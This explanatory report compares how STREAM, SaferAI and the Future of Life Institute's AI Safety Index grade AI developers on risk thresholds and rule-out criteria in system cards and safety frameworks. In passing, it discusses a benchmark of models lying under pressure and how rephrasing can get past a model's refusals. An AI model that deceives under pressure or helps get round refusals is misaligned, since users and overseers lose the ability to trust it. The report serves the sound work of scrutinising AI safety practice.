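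Anthropic received a zero even though its report gave thresholds for individual benchmarks. Reed and colleagues call these thresholds informative but say that Anthropic should also have explained how the results would combine to indicate higher or lower risk. Suppose a company publishes thresholds for six tests, its model exceeds two of them, and the company concludes that the model is safe. A reader cannot tell whether exceeding a third would have changed that conclusion.

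The paper says that no report met "criterion 1.ii", but it describes that criterion as providing example questions, which is item 1(iii) in the standard. The study therefore did not find that all three companies had failed to meet item 1(ii), which is to state what would rule a capability in or out.

Even a stated threshold can be hard to use if it doesn't specify the format of the test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version it recommends, in which a model has to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. If OpenAI had announced that a score below 50% would rule the ability out, o3's score would have ruled it out on the harder version but not on the easier one. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came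 out after its report.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the experts took the harder version of the test. Unlike Google DeepMind's own chart, the expert scores give readers a reason to ask why the company considered the results reassuring, even on the other tests.

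### Who shaped the standard, and what it leaves out

None of STREAM's authors lists an AI developer as their affiliation, but developers influenced the standard. People from frontier AI companies were among the 23 reviewers, and McCaslin and colleagues adjusted the standard after hearing from companies and outside evaluators. They also changed or removed items that reviewers flagged as sensitive, but the items on thresholds remained.

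Evaluators had a more direct role, since METR and SecureBio staff were among the authors. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio worked on both STREAM and the virology test that appears in all three system cards. This overlap matters less than it would if STREAM ranked tests, because STREAM gives no points for choosing a good test. STREAM also acknowledges feedback from Stein-Perlman, so his review and the STREAM study are not fully independent evidence that companies leave out thresholds.

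Five people scored two system cards with a near-final draft of STREAM to check whether different graders would reach similar conclusions, and the wording was then clarified. Reed and colleagues still expect reasonable observers to disagree with some of their grades. They also warn that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry, and their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

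STREAM's restriction to benchmarks may become a bigger problem than its restriction to chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues think many of the items would apply to cyberattacks or AI research with little change. But they also note that many benchmarks are close to saturation and that uplift studies are becoming more important. They offer preliminary advice for uplift studies, including how to recruit participants and keep the control group away from AI tools, but no scoring rubric.

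### STREAM in 2026

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 system card. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites the standard but does not grade a report with it. STREAM takes a lot of work to apply because analysts have to read each report closely and justify every grade.

A newer project, *Evaluation Cards*, has a much wider scope, covering 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It reports whether results are reproducible, how complete their documentation is, where they come from and whether scores are comparable. This information can reveal gaps in reporting, but not whether a score is on the safe side of a developer's threshold.

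Anthropic's practice has also changed since the 2025 comparison. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy names two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but, unlike earlier versions, does not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed them. Anthropic can still put a threshold beside each test in a system card, but it would have difficulty justifying the number, because it considers even the lower capability threshold (help with known weapons) too vague to judge confidently whether a model has reached it.

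## SaferAI's ratings: points for measurable thresholds in safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, now grades only safety frameworks, whereas STREAM gives credit only for what a developer writes in a system card. A company loses points with SaferAI if its framework does not name the result that would trigger stronger safeguards, but it gains none for stating a rule-out criterion in a system card.

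SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said they would fill a gap while governments made no such assessments, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. The most detailed edition is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies.

### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

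Companies in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power are expected to decide how much risk they will accept and then show that they stay below it. Stelling and colleagues ask the same of AI developers, using a scheme that Campos and others proposed in 2025. The first step is to set a risk tolerance, and one of their examples is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage.

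Nobody can measure that chance directly before a model's release, so the developer needs a measurable substitute, which SaferAI calls a key risk indicator. This is usually a test score. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, for example by the share of attempts to bypass it that succeed. The developer sets a threshold for each indicator. If the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second, and if they cannot, the developer stops development or deployment until they can. The developer must also work through how an attack would unfold to explain why this pair of thresholds keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance.

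Suppose a developer adopts the 1% tolerance for cyberattacks. It estimates that, without safeguards, a model that can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks would raise the yearly chance of such damage to 10%. The developer therefore sets its key risk indicator at 60%, or somewhat lower to leave a margin, and requires safeguards that stop at least 90% of attempts. This would bring the risk down to 1% if it falls in proportion to the attacks prevented.

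If the developer leaves out the 60% threshold, it could argue that even a model that solved 70% of the tasks was not dangerous enough to need the safeguards. If it leaves out the tolerance, it has both thresholds but cannot show that they are good enough. Stopping 90% of attacks would be more than enough for a company that accepted a 5% chance of disaster, but too little for one that accepted 0.1%. If it leaves out the threshold for safeguards, it knows when to add them but not how good they have to be.

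The 60% threshold also serves as a rule-out criterion, because a developer whose model scores lower can go ahead without the extra safeguards. SaferAI does not use that term, and none of its criteria specifically addresses what a low score would prove.

One objection is that AI developers cannot yet do this calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking capabilities to it as a limitation of current frameworks. The 10% estimate in the example would be little more than an informed guess. Stelling and colleagues accept that their criteria are aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they argue that AI developers cannot rely on learning from accidents, as older industries did, because some possible harms are irreversible. Publishing even a rough estimate is also useful because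 critics can challenge a figure like 10% more easily than a word like "severe".

### How the points work

The rubric has 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they would lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers tolerances and thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

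Graders give each criterion one of seven scores. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the criterion, 10% if it is "barely acknowledged", and 25% if it is partially addressed. Decent information with important gaps earns 50%, substantial detail with minor gaps 75%, comprehensive detail 90%, and the "highest possible standard" 100%. A statement that a company "may consider" something scores lower than a firm commitment.

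Five criteria deal most directly with tolerances and thresholds:

| Criterion | Share of the total score | Best score by any company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance "at least qualitatively defined for all risks" | 2.3 points | 75% (Meta) |
| Risk tolerance that combines described scenarios with numerical probabilities | 2.3 points | 10% (Meta, OpenAI, Magic) |
| Risk tolerance "expressed fully quantitatively as a product of severity (quantitative) and probability (quantitative)" | 2.3 points | 0% |
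| Key risk indicator thresholds "qualitatively defined for all risks" | 2.2 points | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) |
| Key risk indicator thresholds "quantitatively defined for all risks" | 2.2 points | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Magic) |

Each share is the product of the weights at each level of the rubric. Numerical thresholds make up 45% of the group on key risk indicators, and that group is 30% of the part on putting a risk tolerance into practice. That part is 65% of the dimension, which is 25% of the total. Numerical thresholds therefore make up 2.19% of the total.

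The last two rows partly capture the difference between a capability threshold and a test result. A company that describes dangerous abilities in words can earn points for the description but none for numbers, as Meta did. For full marks on the description, the threshold must also correspond to the tests the company runs, so that the company has as little discretion as possible in judging whether a model has reached the threshold. None of the twelve companies got more than half marks.

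SaferAI gives full marks for numerical thresholds only if a company sets at least one for each type of risk and can measure the indicator before release. OpenAI earned part of its 25% with a threshold for AI that improves itself. A model reaches it if it enables a generational improvement, such as that from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months". The threshold is numerical, but it fits poorly with SaferAI's requirement because no test score before release could show that a model had reached it. OpenAI would have to watch its own research for months to know.

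A company can also get partial credit for choosing something measurable without setting a threshold. Amazon says a model becomes dangerous when it gives "material uplift", and that uplift studies can measure this. Although Amazon never says how much uplift is material, it received 25% for numerical thresholds, the highest score of any company.

The rubric also penalises thresholds that depend on what competitors do. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and Google DeepMind compares its models with widely available ones. A model that would have crossed such a threshold in January might no longer cross it in June if a rival had released something similar in the meantime. The standard can therefore change even though the developer fixed the wording in advance. Stelling and colleagues report the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds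 could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. That may justify responding to competitors, but it has no bearing on what the model itself can do.

### What a missing threshold costs

The next table gives the twelve companies' scores for thresholds in words and in numbers. The last column shows how many points each company would gain if it got full marks on all five criteria and nothing else changed.

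| Company | Total score | Thresholds in words | Thresholds in numbers | Gain from full marks on all five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% | 9.2 points |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 25% | 8.3 points |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 10% | 10.0 points |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 0% | 8.3 points |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 10% | 10.4 points |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% | 10.0 points |
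| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 25% | 9.7 points |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 10% | 9.5 points |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% | 10.9 points |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 25% | 9.5 points |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10.9 points |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 10.9 points |

Anthropic would rise from 34% to about 43%. Most of that gain, 6.4 points, would come from risk tolerance, and only 1.6 points from numerical thresholds. Full marks for numerical thresholds alone would add between 1.6 and 2.2 points to each of the twelve companies' scores. That would move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic if Anthropic's score stayed the same, but the ratings overall would barely change. A company could get zero on all five criteria and still score almost 89%.

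By comparison, an internal audit function that checks the company's AI risk management is worth 2.5 points, slightly more than a complete set of numerical thresholds. These weights make sense for a rating of risk management as a whole, but readers can learn little about thresholds from the total score and have to look up the individual criteria.

A company without thresholds loses slightly more points than the table shows, because other points depend on having them. A further 3.25 points go to companies that show why each pair of thresholds keeps the risk within their tolerance, which they cannot do properly without stating the tolerance and the pair. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion with 50%, and the other eleven companies got 25% or less.

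SaferAI also gives 1.5 points for explaining why elicitation during testing is as thorough as a real attacker's would be. OpenAI got 90% of these points, and five companies got none.

### Why nobody scores well on thresholds

Stelling and colleagues calculate what a company would score if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. In the latest version of the study, the result is 54%, three times the median of 18%. One passage gives 51% instead, because for the risk analysis dimension it uses OpenAI's own score of 28% rather than the 39% that the best practices reach together.

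That 39% is still the lowest score of the four dimensions, far below the 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve their governance by copying banks, airlines and nuclear operators, whereas good methods for setting AI risk tolerances and thresholds may not exist yet. A company looking for a framework to copy when setting numerical thresholds would find none that scored above 25%.

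Missing methods are probably only part of the explanation. A company needs no new science to state the largest number of deaths and the highest probability of harm it would accept, although choosing these limits is unpleasant and defending them in public would be worse. No company has done it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not say what probability of such harm is acceptable. Scientific uncertainty is a better excuse for not knowing which test score corresponds to that probability.

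### The scores from one edition to the next

In October 2024, SaferAI graded six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. It assessed how each company tried to find flaws in its models, modelled threats and planned to reduce risk. Anthropic came first and xAI came last, with a score of zero. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received "weak" ratings, and Meta and Mistral AI received "very weak" ones.

By July 2025, SaferAI was using 65 criteria and a scale from 0% to 100%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. No company was rated better than "weak". MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Meta had risen from 14% the year before, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind for second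 place.

Both the rubric and the evidence changed between these two editions. Stelling and colleagues explain that the first edition covered all public documents, including system cards and research papers, whereas the later method covers only frameworks. A company with a large body of published safety research could therefore lose points without changing anything. Comparing a company's 2024 and 2025 scores, even on the same scale, does not show whether its risk management got better or worse.

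The companies had also changed their policies in ways that would lower their scores under the newer rubric. Anthropic had dropped a numerical safety buffer from its procedures and weakened a security standard a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model the standard applied to. Google DeepMind had removed its fixed schedule for repeating evaluations and made some of its commitments depend on other companies adopting them. SaferAI could separate the two causes by grading the 2024 frameworks with the 2025 rubric, but Stelling and colleagues do not report such scores.

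The twelve-company study is much easier to compare with the July edition, because both graded frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores in its latest version range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer whose framework describes no risk tolerance and no thresholds for risks or safeguards. But Cohere scored highest on one criterion, for clearly explaining how it decides which risks matter most.

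Of the five companies in both editions, xAI's score fell the most, from 18% to 16%, after it replaced its draft framework with a final one. Such a small change may reflect graders revising their judgments, since Anthropic's score fell by one point even though the policy that Stelling and colleagues graded had been in place since May 2025. The study does not cover the third version of Anthropic's policy, which appeared in February 2026, after the assessment period closed.

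### xAI's numbers as a test case

Most frameworks contain too few numerical thresholds to show how SaferAI treats them. xAI's August 2025 framework has two, and xAI says a model must meet both before release.

The first threshold applies to an internal set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with SecureBio. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. The second applies to MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under pressure to lie. The model must be dishonest less than half the time.

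Neither threshold rules out a dangerous ability. The first threshold measures how often a model refuses to help. A model that knows how to make a dangerous virus but refuses 97% of restricted questions would pass xAI's test, while a model that knows nothing about viruses but makes up an answer to one in ten would fail. An attacker who got past the first model's refusals would have access to everything it knows, though a refusal rate may still be useful evidence about safeguards.

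The number is also less strict than it looks, because a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of success, fourteen attempts would give the user a slightly better than even chance of an answer. Refusals to similar questions are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be very different. xAI would have to measure it, and the company doesn't explain in its framework how thoroughly it tries to get past its own safeguards.

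The honesty threshold has even less to do with ability. xAI includes it because it thinks deception may make a loss of control more likely. But a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass, and xAI does not explain why that would be acceptable. A highly capable model could also be honest on this benchmark and still give dangerous help to someone who openly asked for it.

xAI could have set a rule-out criterion with tests it already uses. Its framework lists four that measure dangerous knowledge or skill, on virology, weapons-related knowledge, errors in laboratory protocols and hacking. It has no threshold for any of them, although xAI says it plans to add more thresholds. It also reports that outside assessors found its models less able than a human professional at realistic cyberattacks, again without a score that would have led to the opposite conclusion.

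Stelling and colleagues note that xAI removed the earlier draft's capability thresholds from the August version, and that Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. This does not show why xAI removed them, since it may have decided that they were badly chosen. But without them, readers had no numbers in the framework against which to check a claim that Grok lacked a dangerous ability.

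SaferAI's graders praised the clarity of the two remaining thresholds but gave xAI only 10% for numerical thresholds, because it had not explained how either benchmark related to the risks in question and had not covered nuclear and radiological weapons. That 10% contributed 0.2 points to xAI's total. The graders also quoted the two thresholds under four other criteria, including having a policy to halt deployment, for which xAI scored 50%. Even if all the credit on those five criteria came from the thresholds, they would account for only about 3 of xAI's 16 points.

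A low score for xAI seems right, but it is hard to justify placing it below Amazon. Amazon got 25% on this criterion without giving any number, while xAI gave two and got 10%. A grader could argue that an uplift study measures something much closer to the danger than a refusal rate does, but this criterion is about whether thresholds are numerical, and other criteria cover whether they are well founded. The 15-point difference changes the total by only a third of a point, so it hardly affects the ranking. It matters more to anyone using this criterion alone to see which companies have set thresholds.

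The refusal rate might also belong under the rubric's numerical thresholds for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues give a refusal rate above 99% as an example of such a threshold and say no company has specified one. xAI's rule amounts to a refusal rate above 95% on restricted questions, but the graders counted it as a key risk indicator and gave xAI 0% for numerical safeguard thresholds. They did note that xAI seemed to use the same benchmarks to measure both the danger before safeguards and the risk that remains afterwards.

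xAI has also left itself a way around its thresholds. Its framework says that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, for instance if a model with hacking skills would help defenders more than attackers. That could be true of some models. But xAI does not say what evidence would be enough, so a reader who learns that a model failed the test still cannot predict whether xAI will release it.

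### Grading promises instead of practice

The most serious objection to these ratings is that they measure what companies promise rather than what they do. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, yet released Grok 4 without a system card. Conversely, a careful company may write little about its practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that outsiders cannot tell them apart without independent audits.

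SaferAI's current method gives no credit for the thresholds that Anthropic stated for individual tests in its Claude 4 report. It also would not lower the score of a company that wrote excellent thresholds into its framework and then ignored them in every system card.

The choice of documents can also change how companies rank. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind in the twelve-company study, whereas AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's higher score to its more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release. Google DeepMind publishes much more safety research, but SaferAI does not count it.

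Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for assessing only frameworks. First, a framework is a formal commitment to future practice, while a system card may describe something a company did once. They mention tests that Anthropic described in a 2022 paper but left out of its policy, so a grader could not know whether the company still ran them. Second, companies publish very different amounts, so grading other documents could favour the larger companies. Third, system cards are hard to grade consistently because their detail varies even between models from the same company.

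The last reason is the weakest for thresholds, because an outsider would want to know if a company states a rule-out criterion in one system card and omits it from the next. STREAM's graders managed to score individual tests. SaferAI's researchers deliberately gave up coverage to grade twelve companies on 65 criteria and publish the reasons for all 780 scores.

SaferAI chose criteria that it believes companies should document in public, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good reply to the objection that a low score may be unfair to a company with good private practices, because an outsider who has only the framework cannot hold the company to a threshold in an internal document.

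The law has also made promises more important. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. These requirements support SaferAI's decision to examine what the frameworks commit companies to. They may also discourage precision, because a promise to stop at a score of 60% is easier for regulators to enforce than a promise to act on "meaningful" risk.

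SaferAI mostly checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for its capability thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. The requirement to justify each pair of thresholds offers some protection, but it carries few points, and graders can judge only published reasoning.

The scores also depend on individual judgment. One researcher made the first assessment for three of the dimensions and another for governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Stelling and colleagues also repeatedly disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. But G42's high marks came mainly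 from governance and security, and it got only 10% for numerical thresholds.

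## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index: how its expert panel grades

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of outside experts to give each company letter grades from A+ to F. The index covers both what companies promise in their frameworks, which SaferAI also grades, and what they report in their system cards, which STREAM also grades.

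The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index* since December 2024. The newest, the Summer 2026 edition, came out in July and is still the one on the Index's home page. Last year's winter edition appeared in December, so another may follow soon.

### How evidence becomes a grade

The institute first chooses which companies to grade. For Summer 2026 it consulted Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and considered which companies were still investing in the most advanced systems. It also made sure to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in the first two editions).

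It then collects evidence on 37 indicators, each covering one practice or result, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its models. The indicators belong to six domains. Risk Assessment has six indicators, Current Harms nine and Information Sharing ten, while Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each.

Staff gathered system cards, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results and news reports until 3 June 2026. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, mostly on topics companies publish little about, such as whistleblower protections, external testing and internal use of new models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not.

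The staff arrange all this in grading sheets. For each indicator, the sheets give a definition, a reason for including it and an entry for every company. The sheets also contain extracts from relevant laws and the European Union's code of practice, which reviewers may consult but do not have to apply.

Seven reviewers graded the companies in Summer 2026, all of them volunteers according to the two-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. They give each company one grade per domain and decide how much weight each indicator gets. A written grading scale helps keep them consistent. In the Current Harms domain, for example, a company with "rare moderate failures" deserves a B and one with "occasional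 moderate failures" a C.

An A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score, so every domain counts equally, whether it has four indicators or ten.

Suppose three reviewers give a company B-, C and D+ for Safety Frameworks. These grades are worth 2.7, 2.0 and 1.3 points, so the domain score is their average, 2.0, or a C. One reviewer may have marked the company down heavily for having no measurable thresholds while another ignored the matter, but readers see only the C. SaferAI publishes each company's score for numerical thresholds, but the Index has no such score because its reviewers don't grade individual indicators.

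### Where a missing threshold can count

The importance of thresholds is clearest in the Safety Frameworks domain, even to a reviewer new to the subject. The institute took the domain's four indicators from SaferAI, which also shared the evidence behind its own ratings, but left all the grading to the panel. One indicator, Risk Analysis and Evaluation, covers SaferAI's steps for turning a risk tolerance into measurable thresholds and matching safeguards. Alongside it, reviewers see the European code's call for "clear and measurable thresholds" and an extract from California's law, which requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use.

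In the company entries, the staff described Google DeepMind's thresholds as qualitative throughout. They found that OpenAI had defined its capability thresholds almost entirely in words and had not clearly connected them to particular tests. Meta had set benchmark scores for some cyber risks but disclosed none for chemical and biological risks. xAI had numerical thresholds for both risks its framework covers but had not said which safeguards they would trigger. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no public framework.

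A missing rule-out criterion in a system card belongs under Risk Assessment, where reviewers consider the tests that companies have run. The relevant indicator, Dangerous Capability Evaluations, covers whether a company systematically tests for dangerous abilities before releasing a model, and it directs reviewers to the methods and results in system cards. Its definition does not require the company to state beforehand what result would rule an ability in or out. The legal extracts do not require this either. The European code calls for valid and reproducible tests, and the American state laws call for summaries of the results.

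The sheets do record each company's conclusion about its model and the reasons for it, so an attentive reviewer could notice that a company had reached a reassuring conclusion without a criterion. The instructions would allow that reviewer to lower the company's grade, but they would also allow another reviewer, impressed by the number of tests, to raise it.

This makes the Index better at detecting vague frameworks than unexplained verdicts in system cards. Unexplained verdicts are the bigger problem for a reader who wants to know whether a particular model is safe.

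### How much a threshold could be worth

If every reviewer weighted the four Safety Frameworks indicators equally, Risk Analysis and Evaluation would make up a quarter of one domain out of six, or one twenty-fourth of the overall score. An F is worth 0 points and an A 4, so moving from F to A on this indicator would raise the overall score by 4 ÷ 24, or about 0.17 points. This is only an illustration, because the institute sets no fixed weights.

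The effect is smaller still in Risk Assessment, which has six indicators, and other assumptions give very different results:

| Change | Assumption | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Analysis and Evaluation rises from F to A | Four indicators weigh equally | +0.17 |
| Risk Analysis and Evaluation rises by one full letter | Four indicators weigh equally | +0.04 |
| Dangerous Capability Evaluations rises from F to A | Six indicators weigh equally | +0.11 |
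| Safety Frameworks rises from F to A | Every reviewer grades this domain on thresholds alone | +0.67 |
| One reviewer raises the Safety Frameworks grade by one full letter | Three reviewers grade the domain | +0.06 |

Even 0.17 overstates the contribution of thresholds, because Risk Analysis and Evaluation also covers how much risk a company says it will accept and how well its safeguards must work. However, a reviewer who thought the rest of a framework depended on its thresholds could give them far more than a quarter of the weight, and nobody outside the panel knows whether any reviewer did.

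An extra 0.17 points would not have moved any of the top four companies up a place in Summer 2026, when the smallest gap between them was 0.27, but it could easily have changed a letter grade. OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+, Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI was 0.05 short of a grade above F. With equal weights, OpenAI would have received a C+ if its grade for Risk Analysis and Evaluation had been one full letter higher, or if one reviewer on a panel of three had graded its framework one letter higher.

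Such a change may matter more than its size suggests, because many people will see only the Index's letter grades. In *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) told Fortune readers that few of the winter edition's grades were above a C.

### The grades in four editions

The next table combines the published grades from the 2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Each cell gives the overall grade and score, then the Risk Assessment grade, then the Safety Frameworks grade.

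| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13); C+; D+ | C+ (2.64); C+; C | C+ (2.67); B; C+ | C+ (2.66); C+; B- |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32); C; D- | C (2.10); C; C | C+ (2.31); B; C+ | C (2.28); C+; C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55); C; D- | C- (1.76); C-; D+ | C (2.08); C+; C+ | C (2.01); C+; C |
| Meta | F (0.65); D+; F | D (1.06); D; D+ | D (1.10); D; D+ | D+ (1.32); D+; C- |
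| xAI | D- (0.75); F; F | D (1.23); F; D+ | D (1.17); D; D+ | F (0.65); D-; D |
| Z.ai | D (1.11); D+; F | F (0.62); F; F | D (1.12); D+; D- | D- (0.88); F; D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37); F; F | D (1.02); D; F | F (0.47); F; F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98); D; F | D- (0.87); F; D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33); F; F |

OpenAI's overall grade in the Summer 2026 edition was a C, as the institute's published table shows, though one passage of the report incorrectly lists it as a C+. A C+ starts at 2.3 points, and OpenAI scored 2.28. It had scored 2.31 in the previous edition, so a fall of 0.03 points lowered its grade from a C+ to a C.

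Safety Frameworks grades have risen a good deal since the first edition in 2024, when no company got better than a D+. They rose partly because Meta and xAI had no finished framework to grade that year. The institute also changed its indicators by Summer 2025, so the 2024 grades are the hardest to compare with the rest. Since then, Safety Frameworks has kept the same four indicators and Risk Assessment the same six.

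A company's grade can change even when its framework stays the same. xAI published its framework in August 2025, before the winter edition's evidence cutoff, and had not replaced it by June 2026, yet its Safety Frameworks grade fell from D+ to D. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the panel gave it a C that summer and a C+ in the winter. Reviewers may have learned more about how the companies applied these frameworks. Better frameworks at other companies should not have affected the grades, because the grading scales describe absolute standards.

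Risk Assessment grades changed more. Six of the eight companies in both of the last two editions got a lower grade in Summer 2026. Anthropic fell from 3.18, a B, to a C+, which is at most 2.69. All the companies had released new models between editions, so reviewers had different evidence, and some companies may have tested less thoroughly than before. A stricter panel would also explain a fall across so many companies. Anthropic's drop of at least 0.49 points is nearly three quarters of what it could gain in the domain by going from F to A on Dangerous Capability Evaluations, if the six indicators were weighted equally. The effect of a change in one company's thresholds would be hard to detect among shifts this large.

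### What the reviewers said about thresholds

The reviewers' written comments are more informative about thresholds than their grades. In Summer 2025, one reviewer complained that the reasoning linking a test to the risk it was meant to measure was "usually absent", and had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time". The institute quoted this in its discussion of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only three of the seven companies that reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

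This criticism covers more than missing rule-out criteria. A developer could announce that a score below 40% rules out an ability without explaining why the test is relevant to making a weapon. But a developer that did explain the relevance would find it hard to avoid saying which scores were worrying. Stein-Perlman had made a similar comment about the same three companies a month earlier. The institute responded by recommending that Anthropic, which had the best Risk Assessment grade, explain in its system cards how and why each test relates to a particular risk.

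By the winter, the published criticism of thresholds was mostly about frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reported that thresholds were usually qualitative, vague or unconnected to measurable risk. It praised Meta for basing its thresholds on harmful outcomes but thought Meta's threshold for acting was too high. xAI had numerical thresholds, but it was unclear how they would affect a decision to release a model.

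In Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote that thresholds were "rarely quantitative" and that this weakness had persisted since earlier editions. Outsiders therefore had little idea what evidence would lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. The report's executive summary makes the milder claim that frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". "Rarely quantitative" fits the grading sheets better, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described nearly all their thresholds in words.

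The advice to companies has hardly changed either. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends on its web page that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind make theirs measurable. All three had received similar advice in the winter. Meta now got the same recommendation, although the institute had called its thresholds clear in the winter. One reviewer complained that Meta had left thresholds undisclosed.

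None of this criticism appears in the discussion of Risk Assessment. There the institute listed three omissions that nearly all companies shared: they had not run uplift trials on the models under review, obtained a truly independent review of their tests, or properly examined the risks of using new models internally. The institute did not list the failure to say in advance what result would rule out a danger. Some reviewers may have raised it privately, but the published comments suggest that the panel thinks thresholds belong mainly in a framework.

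The panel's comments give another reason to doubt that thresholds have much effect on grades. Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade rose from C+ to B- in Summer 2026, its best yet and the highest in the domain, even though the panel wanted the company's thresholds replaced. By then Anthropic had stopped naming in advance the tests that would decide its chemical and biological thresholds, and reviewers criticised it for weakening its pledge to pause development. The rise may have been tiny, because Anthropic had scored 2.65 in the winter and a B- starts at 2.7. Reviewers also had other reasons to be impressed, including more detailed risk tiers and a commitment to outside review.

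xAI had the opposite experience. It had set numerical thresholds for both of its risk areas and got a D, while Google DeepMind, with thresholds entirely in words, got a C. One reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company had not said who would act on them. That is a good reason to withhold credit, since a number that triggers nothing protects nobody. It is harder to see why xAI finished only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which got a D- without publishing any framework. Reviewers had given those two some credit for their safety teams and for signing general safety commitments.

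### Whether the panel's grades deserve trust

The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential to allow candid assessment, according to the web page for the Summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). This reason is plausible because several reviewers work in a field where AI companies fund research and hire graduates. But confidentiality also hides how much the reviewers disagreed. An A, a C and an F average to a C, just as three Cs do, but the C is a good summary of expert opinion only when all three reviewers gave it.

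The institute could solve much of this by publishing the grades without names, or at least the highest and lowest in each domain. It could also ask reviewers to grade Risk Analysis and Evaluation separately. The panel asks companies to replace words with numbers, but its own scales separate a B from a C by the difference between "rare" and "occasional". A vague scale does less harm in grading than in a decision to release a dangerous model, but it makes small differences between companies hard to interpret.

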